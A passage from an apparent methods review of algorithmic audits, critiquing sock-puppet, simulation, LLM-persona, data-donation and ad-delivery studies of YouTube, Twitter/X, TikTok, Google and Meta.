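| Training set, with a fringe seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Clearing the watch history after training | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| First level of the tree or tenth | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |
| Logged-in account or browser cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
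| Watching 100% of each training video or 50% | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| Top recommendation or bottom one | 0.16 | −0.65 to 0.98 |

A single seed video generally changed the recommendations more than all 32 training videos did. Chandio and colleagues attribute this to a "recency bias", meaning that YouTube gives the latest video much more weight than earlier ones. The explanation is plausible because depth also had a large effect. However, the researchers used only one seed of each kind, and the two seeds covered different topics, so another pair might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

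How far an auditor follows recommendations matters for any claim about a "rabbit hole". Recommendations beside the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth level averaged 6.0 million and came from fewer channels. An auditor who stops after one video could therefore describe the same site quite differently from one who continues for ten.

Clearing the history removed much of the effect of training, so auditors may be able to reuse accounts. The researchers did not check whether Google still held other data about those accounts.

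Logging in, watching videos to the end and using real clicks made no significant difference. Chandio and colleagues concluded that auditors can skip these steps to save money and effort. The evidence for this is stronger for clicks than for the other two. With only four trees per setting, the interval for watching half or a quarter of each video reaches 1.53 million views, slightly more than the effect of changing the seed after the same training. The interval for logging in reaches 0.99 million, more than the effect of changing the training set with the same seed. Only the result for clicks comes close to ruling out an effect of that size. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the compared pairs of trees overlap, as in Damião and colleagues' audit.

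They also reported no significant difference between the top and bottom recommendations. That is true of popularity and channel diversity, but their interval for topic similarity excludes zero, so an auditor should not assume top and bottom recommendations are interchangeable.

The login result does not justify Ledwich and Zaitsev's assumption about anonymous users, because their data came from visitors with no viewing history. Chandio and colleagues' logged-out puppets kept their cookies, the small files YouTube uses to recognise a browser, and so had a viewing history.

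Differences in method may also explain why Haroon and colleagues disagreed with Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) about whether YouTube's algorithm leans left or right. Chandio and colleagues point out that the two audits used different seeds, watch times and methods of maintaining accounts. Their own results suggest that the seeds and the accounts' histories are more likely explanations than the watch time.

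### How many accounts a puppet follows

On a social network, the feed also depends on whom an account follows. Auditors have often had their puppets follow few accounts. In one 2020 audit of Twitter, each puppet followed between 55 and 59 accounts, although three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 and a third followed more than a thousand.

Nobody outside the company could rerun Twitter with different settings, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti simulated a similar platform. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded 16.7 million displayed tweets and the volunteers' reactions to them. From these data, the researchers trained models to predict whether a given user would like or retweet a given tweet. They then produced timelines for 6,363 real accounts from French political Twitter over 15 days in March 2023. One version ranked the tweets by

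engagement score = P(like) + P(retweet)

and the other showed the newest tweets first. Because the researchers knew exactly how both timelines worked, they could see how an auditor's choices would distort a comparison between them. One such comparison concerns the age of the tweets:

| Simulated audit | Median age, newest first | Median age, ranked by engagement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 friends | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
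| Realistic numbers of friends | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 10 tweets per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50 tweets per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

Nearly all the variation comes from the baseline. A puppet with few friends soon runs out of fresh tweets, so even its chronological timeline contains old ones and the ranking seems to change less. The paper's figures and conclusion support the view that audits using such puppets underestimate the disparity, although the paper also contains a one-sentence warning that they may overestimate it. Short sessions, however, exaggerate the disparity, because the first ten tweets in a chronological timeline are very new.

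The measured effect of ranking on the variety of authors also depends on session length. An auditor who recorded ten tweets per session would find that ranking reduced the effective number of authors by 40 percent. With realistic session lengths, the reduction was 30 percent. Later auditors can start from the volunteers' median session of 30 tweets instead of guessing a length.

### Whose feeds the auditor averages

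An audit's political conclusion can depend on how the auditor groups the accounts. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all 6,363 simulated users together, ranking by engagement increased views of tweets by far-right members of the French parliament by 70 percent. The ranking seemed to favour the right, as Twitter's own researchers had found on the real platform. Within groups of users who shared a political leaning, however, it mostly favoured politicians who agreed with the user. Far-left users saw 42 percent more tweets from communist members and 31 percent fewer from members of the centrist governing party.

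A ranking rule that treats both political sides the same can still increase one side's total exposure. Suppose 60 right-wing and 40 left-wing users each see ten tweets from each side in the chronological feed, while the ranked feed shows everyone 15 tweets from their own side and five from the other. Ranking then raises the total for right-wing tweets from 1,000 to 60 × 15 + 40 × 5 = 1,100 and lowers the total for left-wing tweets from 1,000 to 900. An auditor who reports only the totals will find a bias of 10 percent towards the right and 10 percent against the left. The totals correctly describe what the users saw, but they do not show that the algorithm treats the two sides differently.

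Even a division into left and right can be too coarse. Far-left users in the simulation saw up to twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians. This is hard to explain on a left–right scale, but these politicians shared the users' hostility to elites.

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Among far-left users, ranking reduced the number who saw at least one tweet from the far-left party LFI by 10 percent, but increased total views of the party's tweets by 34 percent.

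The simulation shows how sensitive an audit is to these choices, but it does not measure how biased Twitter was. The models did not include the effect of earlier reactions on later timelines, and the timelines contained only tweets that friends had posted or shared.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

An algorithm selects the short videos in TikTok's main feed, "For You". In July 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of its bots had quickly received more of whatever they lingered on. One bot that lingered on sad videos received a large amount of depressing content in less than half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such rabbit hole, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022).

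In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate earlier audits more systematically. They focused on two academic audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and needed about nine person-months. Some of the obstacles came from the original teams' code and papers. One team's code lacked essential parts, such as the description of its database, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The original researchers also did not always report how long their bots had watched each video.

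Other obstacles came from TikTok. The original bots had followed a sporting event that was long over, so the team had to give its bots new interests. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, which the old programs could not handle. The website's layout changed several times during the study and differed between countries.

The team rewrote the software and collected new data in January and February 2025. In each scenario, two new accounts went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, held about a day apart. One account was the control, and the other differed from it in one way, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos or whether it liked them.

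| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |
| Which action influences the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Does it matter if a bot watches more than 75% of a video? | Hardly | Yes, clearly at 400% |
| What share of videos matches the bot's interests? | 30–50% | 36% |

Three of the four findings no longer held. The new data came more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's, and nobody knows when in that period the results changed. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some scenarios within their own study, they found no significant differences.

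The researchers cannot say how much of the change came from TikTok's algorithm, because the content and the bots' interests were also different. They had also corrected an apparent flaw in the earlier work, in which bots sometimes watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

The new ranking of actions is uncertain. The team judged watching the strongest influence because it reduced the similarity between the treated and control feeds by one or two percentage points, while following and liking did not reduce it. Most scenarios had only one treated account and one control. On a stricter measure, the similarity between feeds from control accounts with the same settings ranged from 2 to 28 percent, so a difference of two points between single accounts could easily be noise.

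The choice of similarity measure also made a large difference. Mosnar and colleagues first calculated the share of hashtags that two videos had in common. By that measure, most accounts outside the United States had almost nothing in common with the American controls, whose feeds were 25 to 38 percent similar to each other. When the team instead counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag or part of one, the foreign accounts were about 65 percent similar to the controls, and the controls were 80 to 90 percent similar to each other. An auditor could therefore describe the effect of location as overwhelming or moderate, depending on the measure.

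### When the platform recognises the bots

Operators try to keep automated accounts out, mostly to stop spam and manipulation. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots during the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the team had to give up.

Bans can distort an audit's results as well as reduce the amount of data. In the location test, the German account was the only foreign one whose feed resembled those of the American controls. TikTok had flagged it as suspicious before it could finish its four sessions, and the researchers suspect that the smaller number of videos explains the resemblance. Someone who saw only the similarity scores might conclude that TikTok treats German and American users alike.

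Attempts to avoid detection can also go wrong. To make bots appear to be in other countries, the team used proxy servers, which pass on traffic under their own internet addresses. Some servers were not in the country the provider had stated, which may have led to the bans. A misplaced server also spoils the treatment, because TikTok may not register the "French" account as being in France.

A platform can also ignore a bot's actions without banning it. Under European data-protection law, users can request a copy of the data a company holds about them, so Mosnar and colleagues requested the records of their own bots. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary people who used only the website, so bot detection was probably not the reason. The recommender may never have received these actions. In that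 case, the weak effect of following a creator would not show how TikTok responds to follows in the mobile app, which most people use.

Chandio and colleagues included the test of real clicks partly because websites may recognise programs that never click. They found no difference between the two groups, but the result would have been the same if YouTube had recognised both as bots. An auditor can check for this by operating a few accounts by hand on a phone and comparing their feeds with the bots' feeds.

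### Accounts driven by language models

Scripted puppets behave in simple ways, and might like every video with a certain hashtag, whatever it shows. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They wrote 14 personas from American census data and a survey-based classification of political attitudes. For each post on X, formerly Twitter, the program sent the text and the persona to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

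The design separates the effects of an account's behaviour from the effects of the user details available to the platform. All accounts with the same persona received the same instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location through their date of birth, display name or IP address. If accounts with a 25-year-old persona received different posts when their stated age was 55, the difference must have been due to the stated age or to chance.

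The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the presidential election, and alternated between X's algorithmic feed and its chronological one. Toxic posts were 39 percent more common in the algorithmic feed and right-leaning posts 23 percent, while the frequency of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. Toxic posts were 80 percent more common for left-leaning personas, with no significant difference for right-leaning ones.

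Changing the stated age, gender or location had little effect on average. Two of 18 tests were significant, but neither was after correction for multiple testing. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that these signals had no effect on any persona. X may therefore respond to them in different directions for different kinds of user, but the researchers rightly call this analysis exploratory.

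GPT-4o does not behave exactly like the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues argue that any *additive* bias cancels when they compare a persona with itself. Suppose R₂₅ and R₅₅ are the shares of toxic posts a real person would see with a stated age of 25 or 55, and the model's habits add the same amount b to both:

(R₅₅ + b) − (R₂₅ + b) = R₅₅ − R₂₅

The algebra is correct, but a bias in behaviour may not be additive on a platform that learns from behaviour. Suppose X initially shows the "older" accounts 1 percentage point more toxic posts. The agent opens the replies to these posts so often that each extra point leads X to add another half point. A real person's reactions would lead X to add only a fifth of a point. The gap grows to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points for the agent and 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 points for the person. The agent's bias has inflated the effect by 60 percent, even though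 both comparisons use a single persona.

The bias also fails to cancel if X uses age only for people who behave in a certain way, such as reading many replies. An agent that reads replies constantly would then reveal an effect that most people never experience. This concern is realistic because the agents opened the replies to 57 percent of posts and liked 5.8 percent, while the volunteers who supplied Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data liked about 0.5 percent of the tweets they saw. The two groups differ in country and period, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

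The treatment may also affect the baseline, which is the chronological feed. Before the experiment, each agent chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. If X suggests different accounts to older users, their chronological feeds will differ too. The researchers subtracted the chronological feed from the algorithmic one, so they could have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

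Lost accounts are a smaller worry. The team planned 1,120 accounts, 280 for each of four conditions, but only 826 passed X's verification. The condition with an unchanged profile started with 219 accounts, and the one with a changed location started with 191. Differences this large between the four conditions would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Morosini and colleagues argue that such failures cannot bias the comparison because accounts with the same persona and condition are interchangeable. But those accounts used different internet addresses, and the ones that passed may have had addresses that X trusted more. After they started running, accounts in each condition stayed active for about 13 days on average.

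The cancellation argument does not apply to comparisons between personas. GPT-4o may imitate conservatives less accurately than progressives, or react more strongly to toxic posts when playing one than the other. Such differences could partly explain why left-leaning personas got 80 percent more toxic posts while right-leaning ones got no significant change. Auditors could test this by running the same personas with a second language model, or with agents whose rate of likes and replies matches records from real users. If the difference between left- and right-leaning personas changed substantially, that would mean it depends on the agents' behaviour as well as on X.

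## Data donated by real users

An auditor can avoid the problem of imitating users by recording what a system shows to real ones. But real users differ in many ways at once, and the auditor gets data only from those who agree to take part.

In *passive recording*, a browser extension stores the pages that users visit, or users download their history from a platform and give it to the auditor. In a *crowdsourced audit*, an extension uses their browsers to send queries that the auditor has chosen. This gives the auditor some control over the inputs, but some users would never have made those searches themselves.

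### Google results before the 2017 German election

*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2019) used a crowdsourced audit to find out how far Google personalised political search results. Six German state media authorities funded the project, and the news site Spiegel Online helped to recruit volunteers. People installed a browser extension for Chrome or Firefox 4,384 times. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the extension searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians, and sent the first page of results to the researchers.

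The 2019 analysis covers Google searches at noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. on 27 days, ending with election day on 24 September 2017. It excludes all weekends except the last because few donors were online. The cleaned data came from 1,759 users, about 507 of them on an average day.

The main measure compares every pair of lists from the same moment:

room for personalisation = average length of the lists − average number of results that two lists share

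The lists usually contained about nine results. The table shows the room for personalisation for four of the 16 search terms.

| Search term | All lists | German-language lists | Lists from Berlin | Berlin, without regional results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | 1.97 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| SPD | 2.82 | 2.23 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Greens | 3.12 | 3.03 | 1.75 | 0.64 |
| CSU | 4.39 | 3.68 | 2.62 | 2.02 |

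Two donors' lists differed by fewer than two results for every politician and by two to four for the parties. Many of the differences were regional. In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, Krafft and Zweig give the example of a user in Berlin who saw the Berlin SPD's page while a user in Munich saw the Munich branch's page.

However, removing regional results also shortens the lists, which reduces the number of results that can differ. For the Greens, the share of differing results in Berlin fell from 19 to 11 percent, so regional pages explain part of the variation. For the CSU, which runs only in Bavaria, the share stayed at about 29 to 30 percent, so the drop from 2.62 to 2.02 came entirely from the shorter lists.

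The researchers also compared the order of the results in three ways. The simplest was to check whether two lists had the same result in the same position. In German-language searches for politicians, the first result differed in 7 percent of pairs of lists and the tenth in 65 percent. This measure can exaggerate differences. For example, the lists A, B, C, D, E and A, X, B, C, D share four of five results, but only the first position matches.

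*Kendall's tau* avoids this problem by comparing the order of pairs of results. It runs from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for lists in the same order, and was mostly above 0.8 for politicians and above 0.7 for parties. The last measure was the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of results that appear in both lists in the same order, even with other results in between. For the politician Dietmar Bartsch, it averaged only 3.7 results in German-language lists, although two lists shared an average of 8.4 results. It should be at least five if the shared results were in nearly the same order, so the program may have counted only unbroken runs.

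Krafft and colleagues concluded that Google left too little room for personalisation to create filter bubbles. The study did not pair each donor's browser with an identical one for comparison, so the differences between donors' result lists also include noise and effects of location. This does not undermine a finding of little personalisation, because the amount of personalisation can be no larger than the total difference. If the lists had differed greatly, the study could not have shown that personalisation was the cause.

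The average could still hide a small group with very different results. Suppose 95 of 100 users see the same nine results and the other five all see a different nine, with no overlap between the two lists. About 9.6 percent of all pairs combine users from the two groups, so the average difference is 0.096 × 9, or 0.86 results, which is the figure for Angela Merkel in the German-language lists. There is no evidence that such a group existed, but the researchers could check by calculating how much each donor's list overlaps with everyone else's.

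Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were not representative and that the study could not control whether they were logged in. The 16 searches ran within about half an hour, so one search could have affected the next. The extension also visibly increased the search volume for two less prominent politicians on Google Trends, a public record of search activity. The researchers expected this to have little effect on the results but could not prove it.

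The researchers dropped the news stories that Google often placed at the top from the analysis, because not every list had them. The extension also did not collect the advertisements and information boxes on the right, according to an earlier and longer report by Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), also called *What did you see?*. The finding therefore concerns the ordinary results for 16 political names, and users could still have seen different news above those results.

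### Advertisements for unproven stem-cell treatments

Google banned advertisements for unproven stem-cell and gene therapies from 1 October 2019. *Data Donations for Mapping Risk in Google Search of Health Queries* (Reber, Krafft and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the advertisements disappeared. A browser extension run by patients, carers and unaffected volunteers searched for Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis or diabetes together with terms such as "stem cells". Automated browsers on servers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia provided a baseline.

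The published results cover Parkinson's disease. Of 162 registered participants, including 24 servers, 102 submitted data, collecting 21,188 advertisements between 30 September 2019 and 11 February 2020. Many came from charities or drug companies, but private clinics continued to advertise unproven treatments after the ban. This finding holds even if the sample is unrepresentative, because a single prohibited advertisement shows that Google did not fully enforce its rule.

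The study is much weaker evidence about how well the ban worked. Reber and colleagues reported that stem-cell advertisements did not become rarer during the study. But they started collecting data only one day before the ban, and the number of daily donations did not settle until mid-November. The number of advertisements could have fallen sharply on 1 October without the study detecting it.

Patients and carers saw an average of 0.76 advertisements per donation, compared with 0.10 for unaffected volunteers and 0.05 for the servers. The researchers suggested that Google's advertising system might already have identified patients as a target audience, but other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. Patients were most strongly represented in Britain, and advertisers can choose which countries to target. Unaffected volunteers may also have been younger and more likely to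 use ad blockers. Attributing the gap to targeting would be an error unless the auditors first compared people in the same country with similar browsers. Patients and carers did not see a larger share of the most problematic advertisements.

The team had trouble recruiting even though several leading research centres helped. People with Parkinson's are diagnosed in their sixties on average, and Reber and colleagues assumed that many use the internet too little to take part. Volunteers had to complete a survey and received no payment, according to the extension's page in the Chrome Web Store. Most real donations arrived when someone opened a browser rather than at the scheduled times, so the auditors could not compare everyone's results from the same moment. In addition, the second-largest group of advertisements used redirecting links that hid their destination. The team concluded in *Crucial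 Challenges in Large-Scale Black Box Analyses* that permanent monitoring would require solving further open problems.

### Who is missing and what is mismeasured

Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, describe a *total-error framework* for data donation. It separates errors of representation, which concern who is in the data, from errors of measurement, which concern how accurately the data describe those people. For an average such as weekly viewing time, the total error is

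(measured average for donors − true average for donors) + (true average for donors − true average for all users)

Suppose users watch an average of ten minutes of extremist videos a week, but donors watch only six. If the extension misses donors' phones, where they do half of this viewing, it records three minutes. The measurement error is 3 − 6 = −3 minutes and the representation error is 6 − 10 = −4 minutes, so the total error is −7 minutes. Recruiting more donors of the same kind would reduce the effect of chance but leave both errors unchanged.

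Many people drop out before they donate anything. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 Facebook users in Germany. About 80 percent were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those, about 27 percent of the whole group, completed the process. People who trusted researchers were more likely both to agree and to finish.

Donation rates also depend on the platform. Wedel and colleagues (2026) compared YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found that TikTok users were the least likely to complete a donation, and that different characteristics predicted donation on different platforms. An auditor who compares donated TikTok and YouTube histories could therefore mistake a difference between the donors for a difference between the algorithms. Carrière and colleagues (2025) recommend planning for errors at every stage from recruitment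 to analysis, because an auditor can record who refused or dropped out only while the study is running.

Auditors can give underrepresented groups more weight, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. In 2020, Chen and colleagues invited 4,000 American survey respondents to install an extension that recorded their browsing, and obtained data from 1,181. Even after weighting to match the adult population, 19 percent of those who installed the extension had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33 percent of all respondents. This matters because the extremist channels in the study were mostly on the far right. The researchers could also have weighted by past vote, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured reasons for not taking part, such as embarrassment about what one watches.

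The table shows how other errors could mislead the auditor of a video site.

| What goes wrong | Kind of error | False conclusion | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers of extremist videos leave the study early | Representation | Extremist viewing is falling | Compare the first week's data of people who left and people who stayed |
| People who own only a phone cannot take part | Representation | All users behave like desktop users | Compare donors' devices with those in a general survey |
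| The extension misses what donors watch in the app | Measurement | Donors watch few short videos | Ask some donors for an export of their account history |
| The site renames its "Subscribed" button and the extension no longer recognises it | Measurement | Recommendations now reach more non-subscribers | Save complete pages and check for sudden changes in the daily counts |
| The platform changes the format of its exports and the program skips a field | Measurement | Users have stopped searching | Test the program on a new export before each round |

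A broken extension harms an audit more than a broken scraper does, because volunteers cannot repeat the browsing that the extension failed to record. Saving complete pages limits the loss but also collects more private information.

Even complete and accurate data from every user would not separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of its users' choices. Studies of extremist videos on YouTube face this problem.

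### What real viewers see on YouTube

Haroon and colleagues' automated accounts, which followed recommendations blindly, received more and more videos that matched their partisan viewing history. Chen and colleagues instead used a browser extension to record real viewers' activity from July to December 2020. The extension recorded each video they watched, the recommendations beside it, and whether they subscribed to the channel.

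They distinguished "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Fifteen percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched one from an extremist channel. Only 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. In a sample of 1,181, that is about seven people, so the findings about heavy viewers rest on very few cases.

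Participants who had expressed more hostility towards women in a 2018 survey spent more time on alternative and extremist YouTube channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of views of such channels. About half of visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through links on social media.

To count "rabbit holes", the researchers applied four conditions one after another:

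| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

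An auditor could describe the final result as one visit in 10,000 or as one participant in 33. Both are correct, but only the first makes the problem sound negligible. The researchers call their figures a lower limit, partly because the extension did not record activity on phones.

Excluding subscribers makes sense if a subscription shows that someone already wanted such videos, but a recommendation may have led them to subscribe months earlier. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and people susceptible to such recommendations may already have subscribed before the study began. The results are therefore good evidence that YouTube rarely led new viewers to these channels in late 2020, but they cannot show how existing viewers first found them.

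These results also do not contradict those of Haroon and colleagues. Almost half of the recommendations beside alternative videos led to other alternative videos. An automated account that started with one and always followed recommendations could therefore easily keep watching them, but most real viewers never started with one.

### Bots that replay real histories

Passive recording cannot show what the same person would have seen after making different choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) therefore combined real histories with automated accounts. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.

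For each history, the main experiment worked as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the order in which a real user had watched them.
2. One bot went on to watch the real user's next 60 videos.
3. The other three chose their next 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
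4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were, using a score for each channel's political leaning.

They defined the user's preference as

preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the videos chosen from recommendations

All four bots had the same history when they separated, so earlier viewing could not explain a difference between them. The researchers used 32 histories from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right channels, and repeated most of the runs to allow for noise. They classified each viewer using only the first 60 videos. If they had also used the next 60, they could have selected people whose viewing was about to become more extreme, which would have exaggerated the preference.

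For centrist viewers, the four bots watched similarly moderate videos. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real user had. This gap was 0.002 to 0.003 points wider for each additional far-right video among the user's first 60, so 20 more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06 points, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation on the partisanship scale.

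In another experiment, bots replayed a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. This fits Chandio and colleagues' finding that YouTube gives recent videos much more weight than older ones. An auditor who looked only at the sidebar would greatly overestimate how quickly a viewer's past stops affecting YouTube's recommendations.

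Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflects users' own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a far-right viewer who simply accepts recommendations will receive ever more extreme videos. The broader conclusion is less secure because the real users' histories probably included videos that YouTube had recommended. The experiment compares ordinary use with blindly following recommendations, so it doesn't show what people would watch without recommendations.

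A moderate average can also hide what a partisan viewer gets from the list. Suppose three of every 30 recommended videos are far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video 10 percent of the time, whereas a user who always picks one of the three will watch only far-right videos. The formula attributes the whole gap to the user's preference. Although the user chose those videos, the recommender offered all of them, and removing them might have changed what the user watched.

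Hosseinmardi and colleagues name several other limits. They ran the bots in early 2023, so the replayed videos were older than many of those YouTube could recommend by then. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected the recommendations. The data exclude phones, and a channel's score may not fit all of its videos. A low score does not necessarily mean that a channel carries balanced political news, because channels about cooking or music can also score near zero.

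An experiment with volunteers could provide the missing comparison between what people watch with and without YouTube's recommendations. A browser extension could hide the recommendations from a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and record what both groups watched. The volunteers might still differ from other users, but random assignment would prevent differences in their preferences from being mistaken for an effect of the recommendations.

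## Experiments on the delivery of advertisements

In the stem-cell study, patients and carers saw more advertisements than other volunteers, but the auditors could not establish why. Audits of advertising made up 12 of the 62 studies in Bandy's review, and most audits of this kind face the same difficulty because three parties influence who sees an advertisement. The advertiser sets the target audience and the budget, other advertisers bid for the same people, and the operator uses an algorithm to predict who will respond.

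Auditors use two designs. In the first, the auditor sets up sock puppets with different profiles and records the advertisements each one receives. The auditor controls the profiles but doesn't know what the advertisers asked for. In the second, the auditor buys advertisements and reads the operator's statistics on who saw them. The auditor then knows what the advertiser asked for but sees only totals, such as the number of women reached.

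### A gap that nobody could attribute

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) used the first design to test whether gender affects the advertisements Google shows. Its program, AdFisher, ran 1,000 fresh browsers in 100 batches of ten. In each batch, AdFisher set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for a randomly chosen half of the browsers and to male for the rest. All the browsers visited 100 employment websites and then collected advertisements from the Times of India's site. AdFisher compared only browsers from the same batch, so changes in the advertisements over time could not distort the result.

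The researchers did not decide in advance which difference to look for. AdFisher learned to predict a browser's gender setting from the advertisements shown to 900 browsers, and then predicted the setting of the other 100. It was right 93 percent of the time, and a permutation test showed that chance alone was very unlikely to produce this accuracy. Testing on separate data kept the search for patterns from causing false alarms.

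The strongest signs of a male profile were two advertisements for a career-coaching service that promised jobs paying more than $200,000. They appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group.

This was the only significant result in five experiments on gender. It remained significant after a correction for the five tests, but the researchers could not reproduce it when they repeated the experiment two months later. By then the coaching advertisements had become rare, appearing only 48 times, all in the male group. The finding is therefore good evidence about one service's advertisements in May 2014, but it provides little evidence about job advertisements in general.

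Random assignment showed that the gender setting affected which ads appeared, but not who was responsible. The coaching service may have asked Google to target men, or Google's software may have learned that men were more likely to click. Other advertisers may also have outbid the service to reach women. Datta and colleagues could not observe any of this and declined to assign blame.

Another of their experiments shows that even the treatment can be ambiguous. Browsers that had visited 100 websites about substance abuse received 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, while the control group received none. Google may have inferred an addiction, or the centre may have been advertising to recent visitors to its site, which was one of the 100.

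### Three causes of the same gap

Meta, which owns Facebook, holds an automatic auction each time it can show someone an advertisement. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Suppose an auditor bids 2 euros per click, and all quality scores are zero.

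| Situation | Viewer | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the auditor's advertisement | Value of the best rival | Does the auditor win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals bid more for women | Man | 1% | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | Yes |
| Rivals bid more for women | Woman | 1% | 2 cents | 2.5 cents | No |
| The algorithm expects fewer clicks from women | Man | 1% | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | Yes |
| The algorithm expects fewer clicks from women | Woman | 0.5% | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | No |

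In both situations, the delivery statistics would show an all-male audience, as they would if the advertiser had targeted only men.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) advertised careers in science and technology to both sexes on Facebook, but more men than women saw the advertisements. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that women clicked more often than men, so a lack of interest among women could not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that women cost more to reach because they are more valuable to advertisers.

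Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running the same advertisement for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached with the lowest budgets, but less than 45 percent with the highest. Neither the targeting nor the content changed, so the budget must have caused the shift. The result fits the idea that advertisements with small budgets lose the auctions to reach women, although the researchers could not see the rival bids.

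Auditors make an error when they attribute differences in who sees an ad to the algorithm without ruling out targeting and competition. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) acknowledges that its observational data cannot support causal claims about algorithmic bias, but still concludes that algorithmic delivery plays a central role in who sees political ads, beyond what advertisers intend. Supporting that conclusion would require an experiment.

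### Changing only the advertisement

Ali and colleagues ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The advertisements all faced the same competitors, so competition could not explain why one reached more men than another. The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black.

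Viewers' reactions could still have caused these differences if Facebook had first shown the advertisements to everyone and then favoured the groups that clicked more. Ali and colleagues tested this with advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics. After six and a half hours, they swapped the two pictures. The proportions of men and women among each advertisement's viewers reversed within an hour, although neither sex had noticeably changed how often it clicked.

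The researchers then took pictures likely to interest mainly men or mainly women and made them 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the target audience was all American adults, men made up 58 percent of the people who were shown the "male" squares and 44 percent of those shown the "female" squares. Viewers could not have told the squares apart, so the difference almost certainly came from software that analysed the image files.

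### Jobs that need the same qualifications

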